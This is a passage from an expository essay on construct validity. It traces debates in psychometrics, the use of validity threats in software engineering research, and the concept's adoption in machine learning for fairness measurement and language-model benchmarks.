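| No real attribute corresponds to "readiness for college" | The construct may still be useful | Matters only if the university claims to measure such an attribute | The test is not valid for measuring it |
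| Schools replace other lessons with vocabulary drill | Counts, and is a fault of measurement if the test's narrow content is to blame | Counts against using the test | Does not affect validity |

Borsboom defended the view that tests themselves are valid or invalid with a joke test that only asks people to write down a number between 70 and 130. If validity belonged to interpretations instead, the interpretation "the answers measure no psychological attribute" would be valid because it has excellent support, even though the test is worthless. In *Validity and Truth*, Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh also argued that calling the interpretation "IQ scores measure intelligence" valid means no more than calling it true.

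Messick attributed validity to interpretations rather than tests because scores depend on the people and the setting as well as the questions. One of Borsboom's own examples illustrates this. The height of grass can measure the genetic quality of the seed, but after a gardener mows half the lawn, it also measures which half was mown. Borsboom would call the measure valid for both. But someone who has only the heights needs to know about the mowing before drawing any conclusion about the seed.

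Validity theorists disagreed about whether a construct must exist for a test to measure it. Borsboom could not see how a test could measure attitudes towards nuclear energy if there were no such attitudes. According to Hathcoat, Messick thought that some constructs correspond to real traits while others are merely useful, and Kane's approach does not require a position on the question. Borsboom did accept that researchers can invent useful quantities. When they calculate socioeconomic status from income, education and neighbourhood, he called the total an index that they construct, and he saw no question of validity for it. Readiness for college may well be the same sort of thing, a collection of skills that universities happen to want.

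The case for counting consequences as part of validity is clearest when a test is used to decide on an action. Shepard describes tests that schools used to decide which children should wait a year before starting regular kindergarten. Studies of the extra year found no academic benefit and some emotional harm, but people did not treat those studies as relevant to the tests' validity. One of the tests supposedly measured "developmental maturity", a label that encouraged parents and teachers to wait for children to mature on their own. Its scores correlated almost as highly with an intelligence test (0.61) as with a set of developmental tasks (0.64). If it was closer to an intelligence test, teaching the children might have been a better response than waiting.

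Borsboom also wanted people to scrutinise such decisions, but under a name other than validity. The measurement researcher Pamela Moss had also once kept consequences out of the definition of validity, but she later included them, partly because she worried that people would otherwise consider them less important.

### Is the unified view too broad to guide anyone?

Shepard agreed with the substance of Messick's view but thought it was unhelpful to practitioners. Messick's chapter is about 100 dense pages long, and like other authors, he described validation as a process that never ends. Shepard feared that testers would conclude that a little evidence of any kind was enough, and that researchers who began with the meaning of scores would never get to the consequences of testing. She preferred to begin by asking what a testing practice is supposed to achieve, and borrowed heavily from Kane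 for this approach.

Borsboom objected that the goals Messick combined can conflict. He imagined a medical training programme that selects applicants from two ethnic groups with an IQ test and wants the test to be unbiased, the predictions to be accurate and the pass mark to be the same for everyone. A simple model shows why it may not be able to have all three. Suppose the test measures ability equally well in both groups, and later performance depends on ability in the same way. The slope of the line that best predicts performance from scores is then

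slope = b × V / (V + E),

where *b* is the effect of ability on performance, *V* is the variance of ability within the group and *E* is the variance of the random error. If *b* is 1 and *E* is 50, the slope is 0.80 in a group where *V* is 200 and 0.67 in a group where *V* is 100. The same score can therefore predict different performance depending on the applicant's group. To hold everyone to the same predicted standard, the programme might need a pass mark of 115 for one group and 120 for the other, which few applicants would consider fair. With a single pass mark, it would not admit the best doctors. And a test with equal slopes would have to measure ability differently in the two groups, which is bias.

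The example refutes the view that every good feature adds to validity. Messick called validity a judgement, which can weigh conflicting goals, but he gave no rule for weighing them, so Shepard's complaint still applies.

In response to the charge that he had overloaded the concept, Messick argued that values were always part of testing and that he had only made them visible. He also found a gap in Kane's algebra example. With an ordinary total score, a student's strength in some skills can make up for weakness in others, even if calculus requires all of them. None of Kane's seven assumptions dealt with this, whereas Messick's list includes the structure of the scoring. A written argument helps testers set priorities, but it can leave out whatever its author did not think of.

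### The knowledge that a causal claim requires

To apply the causal definition, researchers must find out what causes differences in scores. Hathcoat observes that Borsboom gave few details of how to do this. Researchers often fit a statistical model in which an unobserved attribute explains the correlations among answers. A good fit does not establish that the attribute causes the answers, because other models may fit equally well.

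Borsboom and colleagues wanted researchers to study how an attribute affects test answers. In their best example, children say which way a balance scale will tip. Psychologists have theories about the strategies children use at different stages of development, and each strategy leads to mistakes on particular problems. Researchers can therefore predict patterns of right and wrong answers and check whether children show them.

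Few tests have such a theory behind them. Researchers have interviewed people about how they solve SAT questions, which is a first step toward one. Borsboom could rightly reply that being hard to apply does not make a definition wrong. But a university choosing students this year must act on incomplete evidence, and Kane's approach is more useful to it.

The word "measure" is also ambiguous. In *Validity and Truth*, Borsboom and his colleagues showed that under one strict theory of measurement, almost no psychological test measures anything, while under another theory, every test perfectly measures its own average score. Much to their surprise, they concluded that the choice between theories partly involves values, as Messick had said. Borsboom withdrew this conclusion in the preface to his dissertation.

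### The professional Standards

The definition of validity in the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American associations of psychologists and educational researchers publish jointly, is consistent with Messick and Kane's views on the main point. It defines validity as the degree to which theory and evidence "support the interpretations of test scores for proposed uses" (quoted in Shepard, 2016, *Evaluating test validity*). The 1999 edition had a similar definition and included the consequences of testing among its sources of evidence. Neither definition requires the construct to exist.

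Shepard welcomed the definition because it treats interpretation and use as one idea. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, considered this a critical flaw. He argued that support for a score's meaning and support for its use are incompatible concerns, and that using one word for both had held back theory and practice.

### How seldom psychologists estimated validity

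While theorists argued over the definition, most researchers went on using their tests. Schimmack (2021), in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, argued that few of them had followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice to state the degree of a test's validity as definitely as possible. They usually stated only that a measure was valid, and a 2017 review found that the only evidence offered was often the measure's reliability, which does not establish validity.

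Schimmack wanted researchers to estimate how much of the variance in scores comes from the construct. This takes at least three independent methods. Suppose that self-ratings of kindness correlate at 0.42 with friends' ratings and at 0.35 with observed behaviour, and that friends' ratings correlate with behaviour at 0.30. If the methods have nothing in common except kindness, the valid share of the self-ratings is

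0.42 × 0.35 / 0.30 = 0.49,

or 49%. The same calculation gives 36% for friends' ratings and 25% for behaviour. With only the first two methods, a researcher would know that they correlate at 0.42 but not which of them was better.

The limited evidence from real studies suggests that 30% to 50% of the variance in rating scales is valid. Some scales also fail to distinguish between the qualities they list. In one study, mothers, fathers and teachers rated whether children listened and whether they were organised. Correlations between different raters averaged about 0.42 for the same quality and 0.40 for different qualities, so the two items seem to measure the same thing.

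Borsboom would object that such percentages, like the correlations behind them, depend on who takes the test, which is a good reason to report the group along with the figure. Kane objects that most areas lack the theory needed for this work. Schimmack replies that industrial psychologists have produced estimates with quite rudimentary theories. A meta-analysis in their field put the valid share below 50%.

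In 2021 the most widely used measure of self-esteem was still a ten-item scale from 1965, and according to Schimmack nobody had quantified its construct validity. Psychologists often did not meet the standard of construct validity that software engineers and AI researchers adopted from them.

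## Construct validity in software engineering, 1979 to 2023

Construct validity reached software engineering largely through books on experimental design. Donald Campbell, who devised the multitrait-multimethod matrix with Donald Fiske, distinguished in 1957 between *internal validity*, which concerned whether a treatment made a difference in a particular experiment, and *external validity*, which concerned the people, settings and variables to which the effect would generalise. In *Quasi-experimentation* (1979), a book about research in field settings, Thomas Cook and Campbell added *statistical conclusion validity* and construct validity.

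Software researchers adopted this list, and many of their papers now have a "threats to validity" section that addresses each type in turn. In a white paper on empirical research in the field, Perry called construct validity one of the first critical issues in designing any experiment. He relied on two 1990s textbooks on behavioural research.

### Four questions about one experiment

Suppose researchers want to know whether a course on refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does, helps programmers write more maintainable software. They randomly assign 40 programmers to take the course or not, then ask everyone to rewrite the same program. Nobody can directly observe maintainability, which is how easily people can correct and change a program, so the researchers count lines of code and treat shorter programs as more maintainable. On average, the trained programmers'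 versions are 20% shorter.

| Type of validity | What it concerns | Question in the example | Possible threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical conclusion | Whether the supposed cause and effect vary together | Is the difference in length larger than chance would explain? | A few very long programs account for it |
| Internal | Whether the relationship is causal | Did the course make the programs shorter? | Weaker programmers dropped out of the course |
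| Construct | Whether what the researchers studied represents the concepts in their claim | Is a shorter program more maintainable? | Some programmers packed several steps into one line |
| External | Whether the effect holds for other people, settings, treatments and measures | Would the course work in a bank with a twenty-year-old system? | The programmers were students working on a small program |

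These definitions follow *Statistical Conclusion Validity and Internal Validity*, a chapter of a later book in which Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002) revised the list. They use *threat* to mean any specific reason why an inference might be wrong. If the researchers tested 400 programmers and nobody dropped out, they could be fairly sure that the course shortens programs, but they would still know little about its effect on maintainability.

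Improving one type of validity can also weaken another. If every teacher follows the same script, the researchers know more precisely what the course consists of, but their results may not apply to ordinary courses, which vary.

Shadish and colleagues collected threats to validity partly from criticism of past experiments, so that researchers could anticipate objections and design their studies to rule them out. They expected the lists to change and warned that not every threat matters in every field. Software researchers have often used the lists less carefully. In *Standards of Validity and the Validity of Standards in Behavioral Software Engineering Research*, Gren (2018) observed that although guides to validity threats existed, many researchers still failed to address aspects of validity that are essential in quantitative studies of people. Gren wanted to explain construct validity in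 more detail using psychological test theory. Roberto Verdecchia and colleagues later criticised the field for categorising threats inadequately and treating them as an afterthought.

### What lines of code measure

For *Software Engineering Metrics*, Kaner and Bond (2004) searched a large index of computing literature in June of that year and found only 109 references containing the phrase "construct validity". Many of these mentioned it in passing or applied it to surveys of people's attitudes. Few people were asking whether measures of software itself were valid.

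Standard 1061 of the IEEE, an engineering association, allowed engineers to presume that a "direct" metric was valid and use it to validate others. A metric was direct if it did not depend on a measure of any other attribute. One example in the standard was mean time to failure, as a measure of a program's reliability.

Kaner and Bond showed that many other things affect this number. A professional secretary may rarely see a word processor fail, while an occasional typist who uses it in odd ways sees it fail often, and the mean describes neither person's experience. Two weeks between failures is a very poor record for a program used ten minutes a day, but not so bad for one that runs day and night.

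People also have to agree on what a failure is. In Gutenberg, a word processor from 1981, the command "LS" set up scrolling by sentences, so some users typed "DS" to delete a sentence. "DS" deleted the whole screen, which might hold hours of work, and there was no undo command. The manual documented the command, so anyone who defines a failure as a departure from the specification would not count this as one. Kaner and Bond concluded that all metrics need validation, including supposedly direct ones.

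A textbook by Norman Fenton and Shari Lawrence Pfleeger listed lines of code as a direct measure of the length of source code. Even for length, engineers must decide whether to count comments and code that other people wrote. Using the count to measure maintainability requires a much larger inference. A programmer can spread one condition over five lines without making the program harder to change, or put a whole calculation on a single line that the next person finds hard to understand.

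*Construct Validity in Software Engineering Research and Software Metrics* (Ralph and Tempero, 2018) defines construct validity as the degree to which metrics and other instruments measure the properties they are supposed to measure. *Making Software Metrics Useful* (Tempero and Ralph, 2026) reports that developers rarely use metrics for decisions such as whether to reorganise a piece of code, and attributes this to researchers' poor understanding of measurement.

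Tempero and Ralph's main example is *cyclomatic complexity*, a metric that counts the linearly independent paths through code. They test it with Fenton and Pfleeger's *representation condition*, which requires a metric to put things in the same order as a direct comparison would. It is easy to find two functions where the one with more paths seems less complex, so the metric fails as a measure of complexity, although it is a good measure of the number of paths. They compare using it to measure complexity to judging gardens by how few rocks they contain, on the grounds that rocky gardens tend to be harder to manage. Lines of code fail the same test as a measure of maintainability.

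The representation condition assumes that people can tell which of two functions is more complex by comparing them directly. When experienced programmers disagree, the metric has no agreed order to match.

Tempero and Ralph would keep cyclomatic complexity because it correlates with complexity, but they would combine it with indicators of other aspects, such as how deeply the code nests conditions. They object to the search for a single best metric, which has produced many slight variations on old ones. They think anyone who proposes a new metric should say what it counts and what construct it is meant to reflect, explain why the two should be related, and provide evidence of convergent and discriminant validity.

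Ralph, Kuutila and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching Software Metrology*, turn this last demand into a simple check. The smallest correlation among indicators of one construct should be larger than the largest correlation between those indicators and the indicators of another construct. Suppose, with invented numbers and ignoring signs, that researchers propose three indicators of maintainability:

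- The time programmers need to fix a bug correlates at 0.55 with reviewers' ratings of the code.
- Lines of code correlate at 0.35 with repair time and at 0.30 with the ratings.
- Lines of code correlate at 0.80 with the number of classes (units into which many programs are divided), which is an indicator of size.

The smallest correlation within the set is 0.30, well below 0.80, so the set fails. Lines of code appear to belong with the indicators of size. Adding a count without comments and another that includes outside libraries would not solve the problem. These counts would correlate very strongly with the original, but Ralph and colleagues warn that near-identical indicators create only an illusion of validity.

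The check suits constructs that cause all their indicators to rise and fall together, but Ralph and colleagues acknowledge that software quality has several dimensions, such as usability and carbon footprint, which may be weakly or even inversely correlated. If researchers dropped every indicator that did not correlate with the rest, they could lose a dimension that users care about. Ralph and colleagues note that experts disagree on how to model such constructs, and suggest that analysing each dimension separately may be better when there are only a few.

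Lines of code may still help a manager forecast next year's repair costs, as long as the manager doesn't conclude that deleting lines will reduce those costs.

### A minimal definition

The term became much more common after Kaner and Bond's search. Sjøberg and Bergersen found that its use in the software engineering literature increased sevenfold between 2000 and 2019. To find out how researchers were using it, they reviewed 83 articles published in five leading journals between 2015 and 2019. All of the articles reported experiments with people and discussed construct validity.

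Some of the articles dealt with the problem well, either by reusing constructs that others had already validated or by taking steps to make sure that their indicators covered the whole concept without bias. But the articles were inconsistent about what construct validity was. Several used the term for threats to internal, external or statistical conclusion validity, and a few for more basic problems, such as participants who cheated or misunderstood the material.

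Sjøberg and Bergersen responded with a minimal definition, under which construct validity concerns only how adequately researchers define a concept and how well their indicators represent it. The definition allows three kinds of threat to construct validity.

*Inadequate definition* means that researchers define the concept vaguely, ambiguously, or differently from how others understand it. In one reviewed article, a tool detected a particular "code smell", a feature of code that often indicates a deeper problem, but developers did not consider it a smell. Conjointly's *Research Methods Knowledge Base* gives the example of a critic who says that a new type of rehabilitation programme is neither new nor really rehabilitation. In the refactoring experiment, one researcher might take maintainability to mean that the original team can change the program quickly, while another might take it to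 mean that strangers can do so years later.

*Underrepresentation* means the same thing as in psychology. A line count doesn't capture whether names are clear, whether tests exist or whether a change in one place breaks something elsewhere. Studies that use only one indicator are especially vulnerable to this threat.

*Biased representation* means that the indicators systematically misrepresent the concept, or that one of them measures something outside it. Some programming languages need more lines than others for the same task, so comparing line counts across languages would penalise programs for the language they use. Bias can also come from collecting all the data by one method, such as asking programmers to rate their own work. Biased representation overlaps with construct-irrelevant variance.

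Researchers need to know which of these problems they have, because the remedies differ. Adding the number of classes and the average function length to the line count would cover more aspects of the program. But if one tool produced all three figures and ignored the same files each time, the bias would remain. More or better indicators would not help if the researchers had not decided what they meant by maintainability.

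Sjøberg and Bergersen proposed seven guidelines for handling and reporting construct validity, which they hoped would give the field common ground. Their 2023 follow-up gave more specific advice on reporting. They advised authors to discuss only threats to construct validity under that heading and to follow any definition they give. They also advised authors to consider whether the concept itself is well defined and to state clearly which threat affects which construct.

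### Definitions that authors did not follow

In the follow-up, Sjøberg and Bergersen divided the discussions of construct validity in the same 83 articles into 310 segments, each on a single topic and ranging from part of a sentence to a paragraph. Only 27% of the segments described a real threat to construct validity. About two-fifths were relevant when definitions and references to constructs from earlier work were included.

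The other three-fifths were about something else. Internal validity was the most frequent topic overall, appearing in 51 of the articles, usually because participants might have guessed the hypothesis, worried about performing badly or responded to the researchers' expectations. In 33 articles (40%), the discussion contained no threat to construct validity.

Among the real threats, underrepresentation was the most common and inadequate definition was the least common. This may be because researchers had good definitions, but it is also easier to admit that another indicator would have helped than that the concept was vague from the start.

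A majority of the articles (57%) did not define construct validity. Sjøberg and Bergersen checked whether the other 36 followed their own definitions.

| Construct validity concerns | Articles | Did not follow the definition |
|---|---|---|
| The relationship between theory and observation | 15 | 14 |
| The relationship between an experiment's goals and its results | 6 | 4 |
| Whether variables measure what they are intended to measure | 4 | 3 |
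| Whether indicators represent the concept | 3 | 0 |
| Something else | 8 | 3 |
| Total | 36 | 24 |

The 24 articles are two-thirds of those that gave a definition, but only 29% of all 83. Following a definition also doesn't prove that the authors understood the concept. Five of the eight articles in the last category followed their definitions, but that category includes implausible ones, such as the idea that construct validity concerns how an experiment is constructed.

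An experiment on pair programming, in which two people write a program together, illustrates the most common problem. In *Construct Validity a Key Threat to Pair Programming Research*, Gómez and Batún state that threats to construct validity concern the relationship between theory and observation. They then describe the threat as the participants having little or no experience of pair programming and not having worked with their partners before. They do not mention a theory or say which concept this inexperience would lead them to misrepresent.

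Work on AI benchmarks now uses similar wording, including the working definition of a construct validity problem as a misalignment with a researcher's theoretical goals. This definition could go wrong in the same way, because almost any flaw in a study keeps a researcher from reaching some goal. If a developer wants to know whether language models can reason but tests only one model, the main problem is external validity. If the test has only twenty questions, statistical conclusion validity is also a problem. Calling both problems misalignments would obscure the construct validity issue, which is whether the test questions require reasoning.

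The counts are too small to show that this will happen. If we treat the articles as a random sample of similar ones, the 95% confidence interval is about 22% to 96% for 4 out of 6, and about 68% to nearly 100% for 14 out of 15. The evidence against "theory and observation" is therefore fairly strong, at least for papers of this kind, but the evidence against "goals and results" is weak. The wording for benchmarks also differs from both, since it locates the possible misalignment in the measurement and the inference.

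The counts also do not show that the wording caused the mistakes. Sjøberg and Bergersen suspect that construct validity and many of its definitions are hard to understand, but they did not investigate the causes. Some authors may have copied a standard sentence from a textbook without thinking about it, while those who understood the concept chose a more precise definition. In that case, giving everyone the precise definition would improve the section's opening sentence but perhaps little else in the section. All three articles that defined construct validity in terms of indicators and concepts followed their definition, but that is a very small sample, and the two people who judged the articles preferred that definition.

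Whatever definition of construct validity benchmark developers use, they can name the concept and the indicator when they describe a flaw, and then say whether the concept is badly defined, only partly covered or systematically misrepresented. If they can't do this for a particular flaw, it probably isn't a problem of construct validity.

### How much the definition should cover

The minimal definition makes a discussion easier to check. Segments about construct validity in Sjøberg and Bergersen's sense almost always made clear which construct was at risk, and only three were even somewhat unclear. In half of the segments on internal validity, the construct was unclear or somewhat unclear. This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because a segment that doesn't identify a construct is unlikely to be classified under construct validity.

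Other definitions cover more of a study. FORRT's *Construct validity*, an entry in a glossary of research terms, gives a narrow sense, whether a test measures what it claims to measure, and a broad sense that also covers participants, settings and treatments. In 1979, Cook and Campbell mostly limited construct validity to causes and effects, which some readers took to mean that describing the people and settings was trivial. Shadish and colleagues adopted the broad sense in 2002.

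Under the broad definition, Gómez and Batún may have classified their threat correctly. People usually recommend pair programming as a regular way of working, so two strangers trying it for the first time may be a poor example of it. The experiment could then show the effect of a first attempt at pair programming, while its conclusions are about pair programming in general. Their paragraph, however, leaves the reader to work out this argument.

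The boundary between construct validity and internal validity is also less clear than the minimal definition suggests. Shadish and colleagues open their chapter with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to solve mathematics problems by tapping out the answers with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst concluded that Hans was responding to subtle cues from people who expected him to start and stop tapping at certain points. Sjøberg and Bergersen count researchers' expectations as a threat to internal validity, because these expectations can produce an effect that the treatment did not cause. But in Hans's case, people's expectations also meant that his taps did not indicate mathematical ability, which is a failure of construct validity on any definition.

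Sjøberg and Bergersen acknowledge that not everyone will agree with their definition. Several segments they assigned to internal validity would have counted as construct validity under Cook and Campbell's 1979 definition, though they add that Shadish and colleagues no longer included some of these threats, such as guessing the hypothesis, in 2002. Since internal validity was the most frequent topic, the figure of 27% could rise considerably under a broader definition, but cheating and a lack of time would still not count as threats to construct validity.

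The two researchers also read and classified the segments together, discussing them until they agreed, instead of working separately and reporting how often their judgements matched. They describe their reliance on a single subjective method as a threat to their own study. They do not generalise the figures beyond the 83 articles, although they suspect that the problems are more common in less prestigious publications. Because they classified only the passages about threats to construct validity, an article that justified its measures when describing its methods could still appear to have ignored construct validity.

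Even Shadish and colleagues did not follow Messick in extending validity to the consequences of using a measure. In *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference*, they argued that whether a claim is true and whether its effects are good are separate questions. For example, an astrologer's advice to avoid alienating your coworkers may be good even if it has nothing to do with the stars. They also feared that if validity depended on social consequences, people with political power could decide what counted as valid.

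For software metrics, the two questions are sometimes hard to separate. If a company pays programmers by the line, they have a reason to write longer programs than necessary. The extra cost is a consequence of the policy, which Shadish and colleagues would evaluate separately. But the padding also changes what the line count measures, because a long program may now reflect the pay policy more than the size of the task. Even under the minimal definition, the company would have to check the measure again after introducing the policy.

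Researchers cannot validate a measure by writing a paragraph about threats to validity, whichever definition of construct validity they choose. In *Psychometrics in Behavioral Software Engineering*, Graziotin, Lenberg and colleagues (2022) want researchers who study programmers to adopt psychologists' methods for developing and testing instruments, and to publish more studies designed mainly to validate an instrument. They also point out that evidence of construct validity accumulates over many studies.

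Ralph and colleagues make the same demand of technical measures, and want researchers to investigate the validity of their metrics as well as discuss it. In the refactoring experiment, the researchers could give the rewritten programs to programmers who have never seen them, ask for the same set of changes, and record how long the work takes and how many new errors it introduces. If the shorter programs were no quicker or safer to change, the researchers would have good reason to stop measuring maintainability by line count. They might also find that the course had improved maintainability in ways unrelated to length.

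## Machine learning adopts the concept, 2021 to 2024

Machine learning researchers took construct validity from the social sciences, whereas software researchers had taken it from books on experimental design. One of its first uses in machine learning was on systems that make decisions about people. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019), presented at a conference in March 2021, observed that computer scientists mostly judge a model by how well it predicts unseen data. A model can pass that test and still do harm, because the quantity it predicts may not be the one its users care about.

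### Risk scores as measurements

In the US healthcare system, models help choose patients for programmes that give extra support to people with complex health problems. The places are meant for the patients who would benefit most. The models' designers assumed that these were the patients with the greatest need for care, and many used the cost of a patient's care to represent that need. This replaced a difficult measurement with the ordinary problem of predicting future costs from past costs.

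But costs depend on a patient's access to care as well as on health. When Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined one such model, they found that Black and white patients with similar predicted costs differed in health, because similar needs had led to very different spending. Only 18% of the patients the model selected were Black. Even a model that predicted every patient's costs perfectly would have mismeasured their needs.

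The developers of COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant in the US justice system will reoffend, made a similar choice when they defined reoffending as a new arrest within two years. Police arrest some innocent people and miss many crimes, so the score partly reflects how the police work. Jacobs and Wallach warn that comparing COMPAS with another score based on arrests could be falsely reassuring, since both would contain the same mistake.

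Collecting more data doesn't remove this kind of error. If someone measures a person's height many times with a ruler, each reading is

ĥₙ = h + εₙ,

where *h* is the true height and *εₙ* is the error in that reading. If the errors average zero, the mean of many readings approaches *h*. On dating websites, however, both men and women overstate their height, and men do so more often and by more. The average of a million profiles would be very precise and still too high, and it would exaggerate the difference between men and women.

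Jacobs and Wallach combined work from political science, education and psychology into a list of seven aspects of construct validity. Several of their examples are about value-added models, which rate teachers by changes in their students' test scores.

| Aspect | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the measurements look plausible? | A respected teacher scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next |
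| Content | Does the measure cover the construct, and only the construct? | Arrest records include false arrests and omit undetected crimes |
| Convergent | Does it agree with other measures that researchers have validated? | A teacher with excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and students' parents got a low score |
| Discriminant | Does it avoid capturing other constructs? | Care costs reflect access to care as well as need |
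| Predictive | Does it predict related facts that the model doesn't use? | Patients with equal predicted costs differed in health |
| Hypothesis | Does it support what researchers already believe about the construct? | Income, used as a measure of social position, makes wealthy students look like healthy poor people |
| Consequential | What happens when people use the measurements? | Teachers "teach to the test", and some lost their jobs over doubtful scores |

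Counting how many of the table's aspects a measure satisfies would be misleading because the aspects are not independent. The care model does badly on at least three of them for the same reason, which is that spending depends on access.

### Two measures of fairness

Jacobs and Wallach then applied the same reasoning to fairness. Julia Angwin and colleagues had shown that COMPAS more often wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk and white defendants as low risk. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that a high rating meant the same for both groups, because the same share of Black and white defendants with that rating went on to reoffend.

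Both claims can be true of the same score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 500 of 1,000 defendants in group A and 300 of 1,000 in group B will be arrested again. In each group, the program gives 70% of these people a high rating, and 70% of everyone with a high rating is arrested again. In group A, 500 people then have a high rating, and 150 of them are not arrested again. Those 150 are 30% of everyone in the group who is not arrested again. In group B, 300 people have a high rating and 90 of them are not arrested again, which is about 13% of the 700 who are not. As long as the groups have different rates of rearrest and the predictions are imperfect, nobody can adjust the score to satisfy both Angwin and Northpointe.

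Jacobs and Wallach concluded that the two sides had different ideas of what fairness is, rather than rival measures of the same idea, and that choosing between those ideas is a choice of values. Presenting the dispute as mathematical makes it harder for defendants and the public to take part. This seems right, although the mathematics did contribute by showing that people have to choose.

Some social scientists hold that a concept needs a single agreed meaning before anyone can judge whether a measure covers it. Jacobs and Wallach thought this impractical for contested concepts and asked only that researchers state which meaning they are using. Developers who say a model "understands language" rarely specify what they mean by it.

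### Can a finite benchmark stand for a general ability?

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) takes its argument from a children's book. In the book, Grover from *Sesame Street* visits a museum that supposedly contains everything in the whole wide world. Its rooms include a Tall Hall and a Carrot Room, and a door labelled "Everything Else" leads outside.

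Researchers had once claimed less for their benchmarks. In the 1980s, researchers in speech recognition and machine translation adopted what became known as the *common task framework*, in which competitors train their systems on the same public data and submit them to a referee for scoring. These tasks were narrow and practical, so people could judge a benchmark by whether it resembled the work they wanted a computer to do.

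ImageNet and GLUE came to represent much more than the tasks they contain. ImageNet is a very large collection of labelled photographs, and one of its creators described it as an attempt to map the entire world of objects. GLUE, the General Language Understanding Evaluation, is a set of nine English-language tasks. When a Microsoft model passed the human score on SuperGLUE, GLUE's harder successor, in January 2021, the company called this "an important milestone toward general AI".

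Raji and colleagues compared these claims with how the benchmarks were built. GLUE's creators informally surveyed colleagues, collected 30 proposals and narrowed them down largely on practical grounds, such as licensing, file formats and whether models still had room to improve. To test language understanding in general, they should have chosen the tasks systematically or from a theory of what understanding involves. The tasks hardly tested how context changes what a speaker means. ImageNet took its categories from WordNet, a dictionary-like database that linguists had built for another purpose. About 45% of its images came from the United States, compared with roughly 1% each from China and India.

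Averaging over many tasks doesn't produce a general score either, because the same score can mean different things on different tasks. The computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff pointed out that 80% accuracy may be good enough for classifying irises but not for deciding which mushrooms to eat.

Raji and colleagues accepted that a high GLUE score shows that a model can transfer what it has learned between GLUE's tasks. They denied that this amounts to understanding language, or that it would if GLUE had more tasks. They recommended that benchmarks return to well-defined tasks in a particular context, and that researchers investigate broader abilities by other means, such as systematic test suites, audits, error analysis and experiments that remove one component of a system at a time.

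The weakest part of this argument is its objection that benchmarks are finite. A spelling test of fifty words can show how well a pupil spells ten thousand if the teacher draws the fifty at random from the full list. No such list existed for GLUE, because nobody had defined language understanding well enough to sample from it. Even without one, GLUE's creators could have gathered the kind of evidence that Cronbach and Meehl wanted by predicting from a theory what high-scoring models would and would not be able to do. Raji and colleagues therefore made a strong case that these two benchmarks did not support the claims people based on them, but a weaker case that no benchmark could.

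Their definition of construct validity is also flawed. They call it an external validity issue and explain it as how well "constructed" the experimental setting is in relation to a claim. Sjøberg and Bergersen found a similar misreading of "construct" in software engineering. The analysis of ImageNet and GLUE is sounder because it identifies the construct in each case and explains what the tasks leave out.

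### Conditions for a good language benchmark

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, thought benchmarking was broken and wanted to repair it. Models had matched or exceeded human scores on GLUE, yet experts could easily write simple examples that those models failed. Bowman and Dahl distinguished a task, such as answering questions about a passage, from a benchmark, which tests that task with particular texts and a particular metric. They wrote that no general method can prove that a benchmark faithfully measures a task, but that researchers should make the connection as strong as they can.

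Bowman and Dahl considered a benchmark valid if a much higher score is strong evidence that a system is better at the task. They gave three minimum conditions. The test data must reflect the full range of words and constructions people use in the relevant setting. The data must plausibly test every language skill the task requires. And the data must be free enough of accidental clues that a system can't reach near-human scores without those skills. The first two conditions guard against construct underrepresentation and the third against construct-irrelevant variance, although Bowman and Dahl did not use these terms.

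No common way of collecting data easily met the conditions. Naturally occurring text often tests factual knowledge more than language skill. Experts tend to write examples about phenomena researchers already study, while paid non-experts produce many easy, repetitive ones.

A fourth method, *adversarial filtering*, keeps only the examples that an existing model gets wrong. Suppose model A fails on 200 of 1,000 questions, and those 200 become the benchmark. Model B also fails on 200 of the original questions, but a different 200. Model B now scores 100% and model A scores 0%, although they are equally accurate on the original questions. The method keeps scores low for a while, which can make the benchmark look rigorous, but it favours models whose mistakes differ from those of the model used for filtering. It can also remove whole skills from the test because that model already had them.

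Besides validity, Bowman and Dahl asked for reliable labels, adequate statistical power and some penalty for socially biased models. Labels also affect validity. People can reasonably disagree about whether "Ed ate a burrito" implies "Ed ate a sandwich", and one study found significant ambiguity in 20% of the examples it took from several datasets of such questions. If a benchmark counts the majority's answer as correct, a model can learn from the training data to predict that answer. It may then outscore individual people, who give their own opinions, without understanding the sentences any better than they do.

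Statistical power is what Shadish and colleagues would have called a matter of statistical conclusion validity. Going from 80% to 81% removes one error in twenty, and so does going from 98% to 98.1%. Bowman and Dahl estimated that detecting the second improvement takes about a hundred times as many questions, because the difference is ten times smaller and the required sample grows with its inverse square. This overstates the increase if the two models' results are statistically independent. Scores near the ceiling vary less, and the standard formula,

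n ∝ p(1 − p) / d²,

where *p* is the accuracy and *d* the difference to detect, then gives a factor of about 12. Even so, large benchmarks are expensive. Bowman and Dahl calculated that 500,000 simple examples with ten labels each would cost over $1 million at $15 an hour.

For social bias, they suggested extra test sets that evaluators would run alongside the main one. SuperGLUE already required such a test, but most papers reporting SuperGLUE results left out the bias score.

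Bowman and Dahl also expected any clear improvement on a valid benchmark to carry over to other valid data for the same task. Checking this amounts to a test of convergent validity. But the test requires a second benchmark already known to be valid, and two benchmarks with the same accidental clues to the answers would also agree.

Bowman and Dahl's disagreement with Raji and colleagues is smaller than it first appears. They wanted to test understanding within a specified task, variety of language and subject area, a much more modest goal than testing language understanding in general. Their proposals would improve such a benchmark but would not justify Microsoft's claim about SuperGLUE.

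### The Key Problem

By 2024, language models were writing free text instead of choosing from a short list of labels, which made even a single answer hard to score. Biderman and colleagues, many of them at the research group EleutherAI, called this the *Key Problem*: people can express the same idea in many ways, and the best tools for recognising that two sentences mean the same thing are language models, the same kind of system the evaluator is testing.

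Human experts can judge whether two answers are equivalent, but they are expensive and make mistakes in complex judgements, such as whether a long answer is factually correct. Older automatic metrics, such as BLEU and ROUGE, compare the words in an answer with those in a reference answer, so they can score a wrong answer above a correct one. If the reference is "Water boils at 100 degrees", the correct answer "It turns to steam at 212 °F" shares almost no words with it, while the wrong answer "Water never boils at 100 degrees" contains all of its words.

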